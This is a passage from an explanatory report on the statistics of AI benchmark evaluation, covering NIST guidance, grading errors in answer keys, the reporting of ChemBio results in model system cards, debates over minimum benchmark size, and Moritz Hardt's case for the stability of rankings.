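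| NAAIMES | Balance statistical power against budget | Leaves interpretation of results to other guidance | Inspect items by hand where possible, and compare automatic grades with human ones |
| NIST, AI 800-3 (summary) | No minimum given | Match it to the kind of accuracy claimed | Use estimates of difficulty to find suspicious questions |

None of the four entries includes a minimum number of items or calls for an estimated rate of errors in the answer key, which readers would need to correct a score. All four are voluntary. NAAIMES points to a stricter text, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

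AI 800-3, which NIST published in February 2026, focuses on statistical analysis. NIST asks evaluators to state which kind of accuracy they are estimating and what assumptions they make. NIST also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which estimate an ability for each AI system and a difficulty for each question, then use both to calculate the chance of a right answer. These models often give narrower margins of error than simple averages, but only if their extra assumptions hold.

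They can also show whether an evaluator should add questions or runs. NIST tested a group of language models on reading tables and on spotting invalid logical arguments, and the models averaged about 83% on both. Results on the table questions varied more from question to question, so new questions would do more to improve precision. The logic results varied more between runs of the same question, so repeated runs would help more there than on the tables.

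A second NIST document, AI 800-2, covers evaluation from choosing a benchmark to reporting results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University support the draft's advice to report qualified claims and item-level results, but ask for a clearer warning about grading errors.

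The Princeton researchers studied whether AI agents can tell when they are likely to fail. On τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, grading errors made agents look overconfident. Suppose an agent is 95% sure of each answer and is right 95% of the time. If 10% of the answer keys are wrong and the agent never matches a wrong one, its recorded accuracy is 85.5%, and it appears overconfident by almost ten percentage points. When the researchers used only tasks without known grading errors, nearly every agent's confidence matched its recorded accuracy more closely.

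In July 2026 NIST also launched its own programme to evaluate models on datasets their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Outside experts can contribute the datasets. As with FrontierMath, secrecy protects against contamination but makes wrong answers in the datasets harder to find.

### Reports that accompany new models

Developers publish safety test results in model reports, also called system cards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three of these with the STREAM standard. The reports, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the most detailed of spring 2025. For most of the evaluations, two analysts scored the reporting separately, then all three authors settled any disagreements. The authors then invited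 the companies to object.

Of the 23 criteria for individual evaluations or for the report as a whole, eight were each fully met by at least one report, and another eight were each partly met by at least one. No report met the other seven. No report gave an example question from the benchmarks or stated concretely what result would have disproved its conclusions about the model's abilities.

All three reports included a version of the same virology test. Only Google DeepMind's gave labelled confidence intervals for it, but that report left out the human expert scores that the other two included. A reader needs both the intervals and the expert scores to judge whether a model is better than an expert.

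Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. If a model got about half of them right, the margin of error would be roughly 16 percentage points. Reed and colleagues criticize the report for not including an example question, because readers could not tell whether the test required recall of facts or detailed planning.

The way a developer scores a test can also hide a difference between models that the test has enough items to detect. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the virology test when they had to pick one correct answer. The test's makers recommend a harder version, in which a model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

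Some later evaluations include more of this information. When METR revised its time-horizon test in January 2026, it reported the number of tasks, an interval for each system, and the number of tasks it had repaired or removed.

### Should there be a minimum number of items?

A fixed minimum would be simple to enforce. If Miller's advice that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions became a rule, a reviewer could check compliance in seconds.

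The main objection to the rule is cost. The set of 510 expert-reviewed contracts cost an estimated $2 million, so 1,000 would cost about $3.9 million at the same rate. METR's 228 tasks and the AI Security Institute's simulated network would fail the rule. Builders would also have a reason to write short questions with easily checked answers instead of realistic tasks, which are already scarce. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed had models carry out complete real-world tasks. The researchers argue that a small, well-chosen set can be a more valid test than a larger one.

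Benchmarks would also be easy to pad. A builder with 100 problems could have a language model reword each one nine times and publish 1,000 items. The 900 rewordings would add far less precision than 900 new problems, because the items would come in clusters of ten versions of the same problem. Nearly half of the benchmarks in the review already used synthetic examples to increase their size.

The number of test cases an evaluation needs also depends on the claim it has to support. A thousand are far more than it takes to distinguish a system that fails every task from one that solves most of them, but too few to show that a failure rate is below 0.1%.

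Alternatively, evaluators could state the minimum detectable difference and the result of an audit. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks and can detect gaps of about six points, and experts who re-solved a random 100 tasks found three wrong answers in the answer key. The Wilson interval for the error rate is 1% to 8.5%. A reader can accept a 15-point lead, provided the errors don't favour one system, and reject a two-point lead. The reader can also see that 95% may be close to the highest possible score.

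These statements are harder to check than a minimum size, because the detectable difference depends on how often the two systems disagree. With 500 shared tasks, the detectable difference is 6.2 points if they disagree on 25% of tasks but 2.8 points if they disagree on 5%. An evaluator could make a test look sensitive by assuming the lower disagreement rate, so they should also report the rate they observed. The audit needs similar detail, including how the auditors chose the items and whether they saw the listed answers first.

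A minimum number of cases makes sense for some decisions, if it is based on the claim being tested. For example, a regulator who sets a maximum acceptable failure rate can use the rule of three to calculate how many failure-free cases to require.

### Moritz Hardt's case for rankings

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the Ladder paper on reused test sets, has since written a book about benchmarks. Quanta Magazine reported in October 2026 that he considers them "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" because researchers ignored statistical advice to keep test sets locked away and still made progress.

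Hardt's essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* explains this success by separating rankings from scores. A model's accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even a similar one, but the order of the models tends to stay the same. Researchers tested this by building ImageNot, a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately different, filled with noisy web material. When they trained the main image classifiers of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the classifiers ranked in the same order. Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet test shows the same pattern.

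If Hardt is right, a benchmark with some wrong answers in its key can still guide research well, as long as it has enough items to tell the models apart. The argument gives less support to safety claims, which usually concern a model's absolute level of performance. A developer who wants to show that a model is less capable than a human expert, or fails less than once in 1,000 uses, needs the score itself to be accurate.

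Hardt also doubts that rankings of language models are as stable as those of image classifiers. Developers train language models on huge collections of web text, so one model may have seen far more material resembling the test than another. He suggests training every model on the same task-specific data just before the test, so that all are equally prepared.

Leaderboards also now combine many tasks into one ranking, which can change when someone adds a weak model. Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's rank over three tasks. Model A beats model B on two tasks and loses the third, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Two weaker models then join, finishing last on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A's average rank worsens to 2.0 while B's stays at 1.67, so B now leads. More items per task wouldn't prevent this reversal, which happens even though neither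 A's nor B's answers have changed.

Hardt's last problem is that models are becoming better than the people who evaluate them. Using other models as graders helps only a little. When the model under test is at least as good as the grader, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would.
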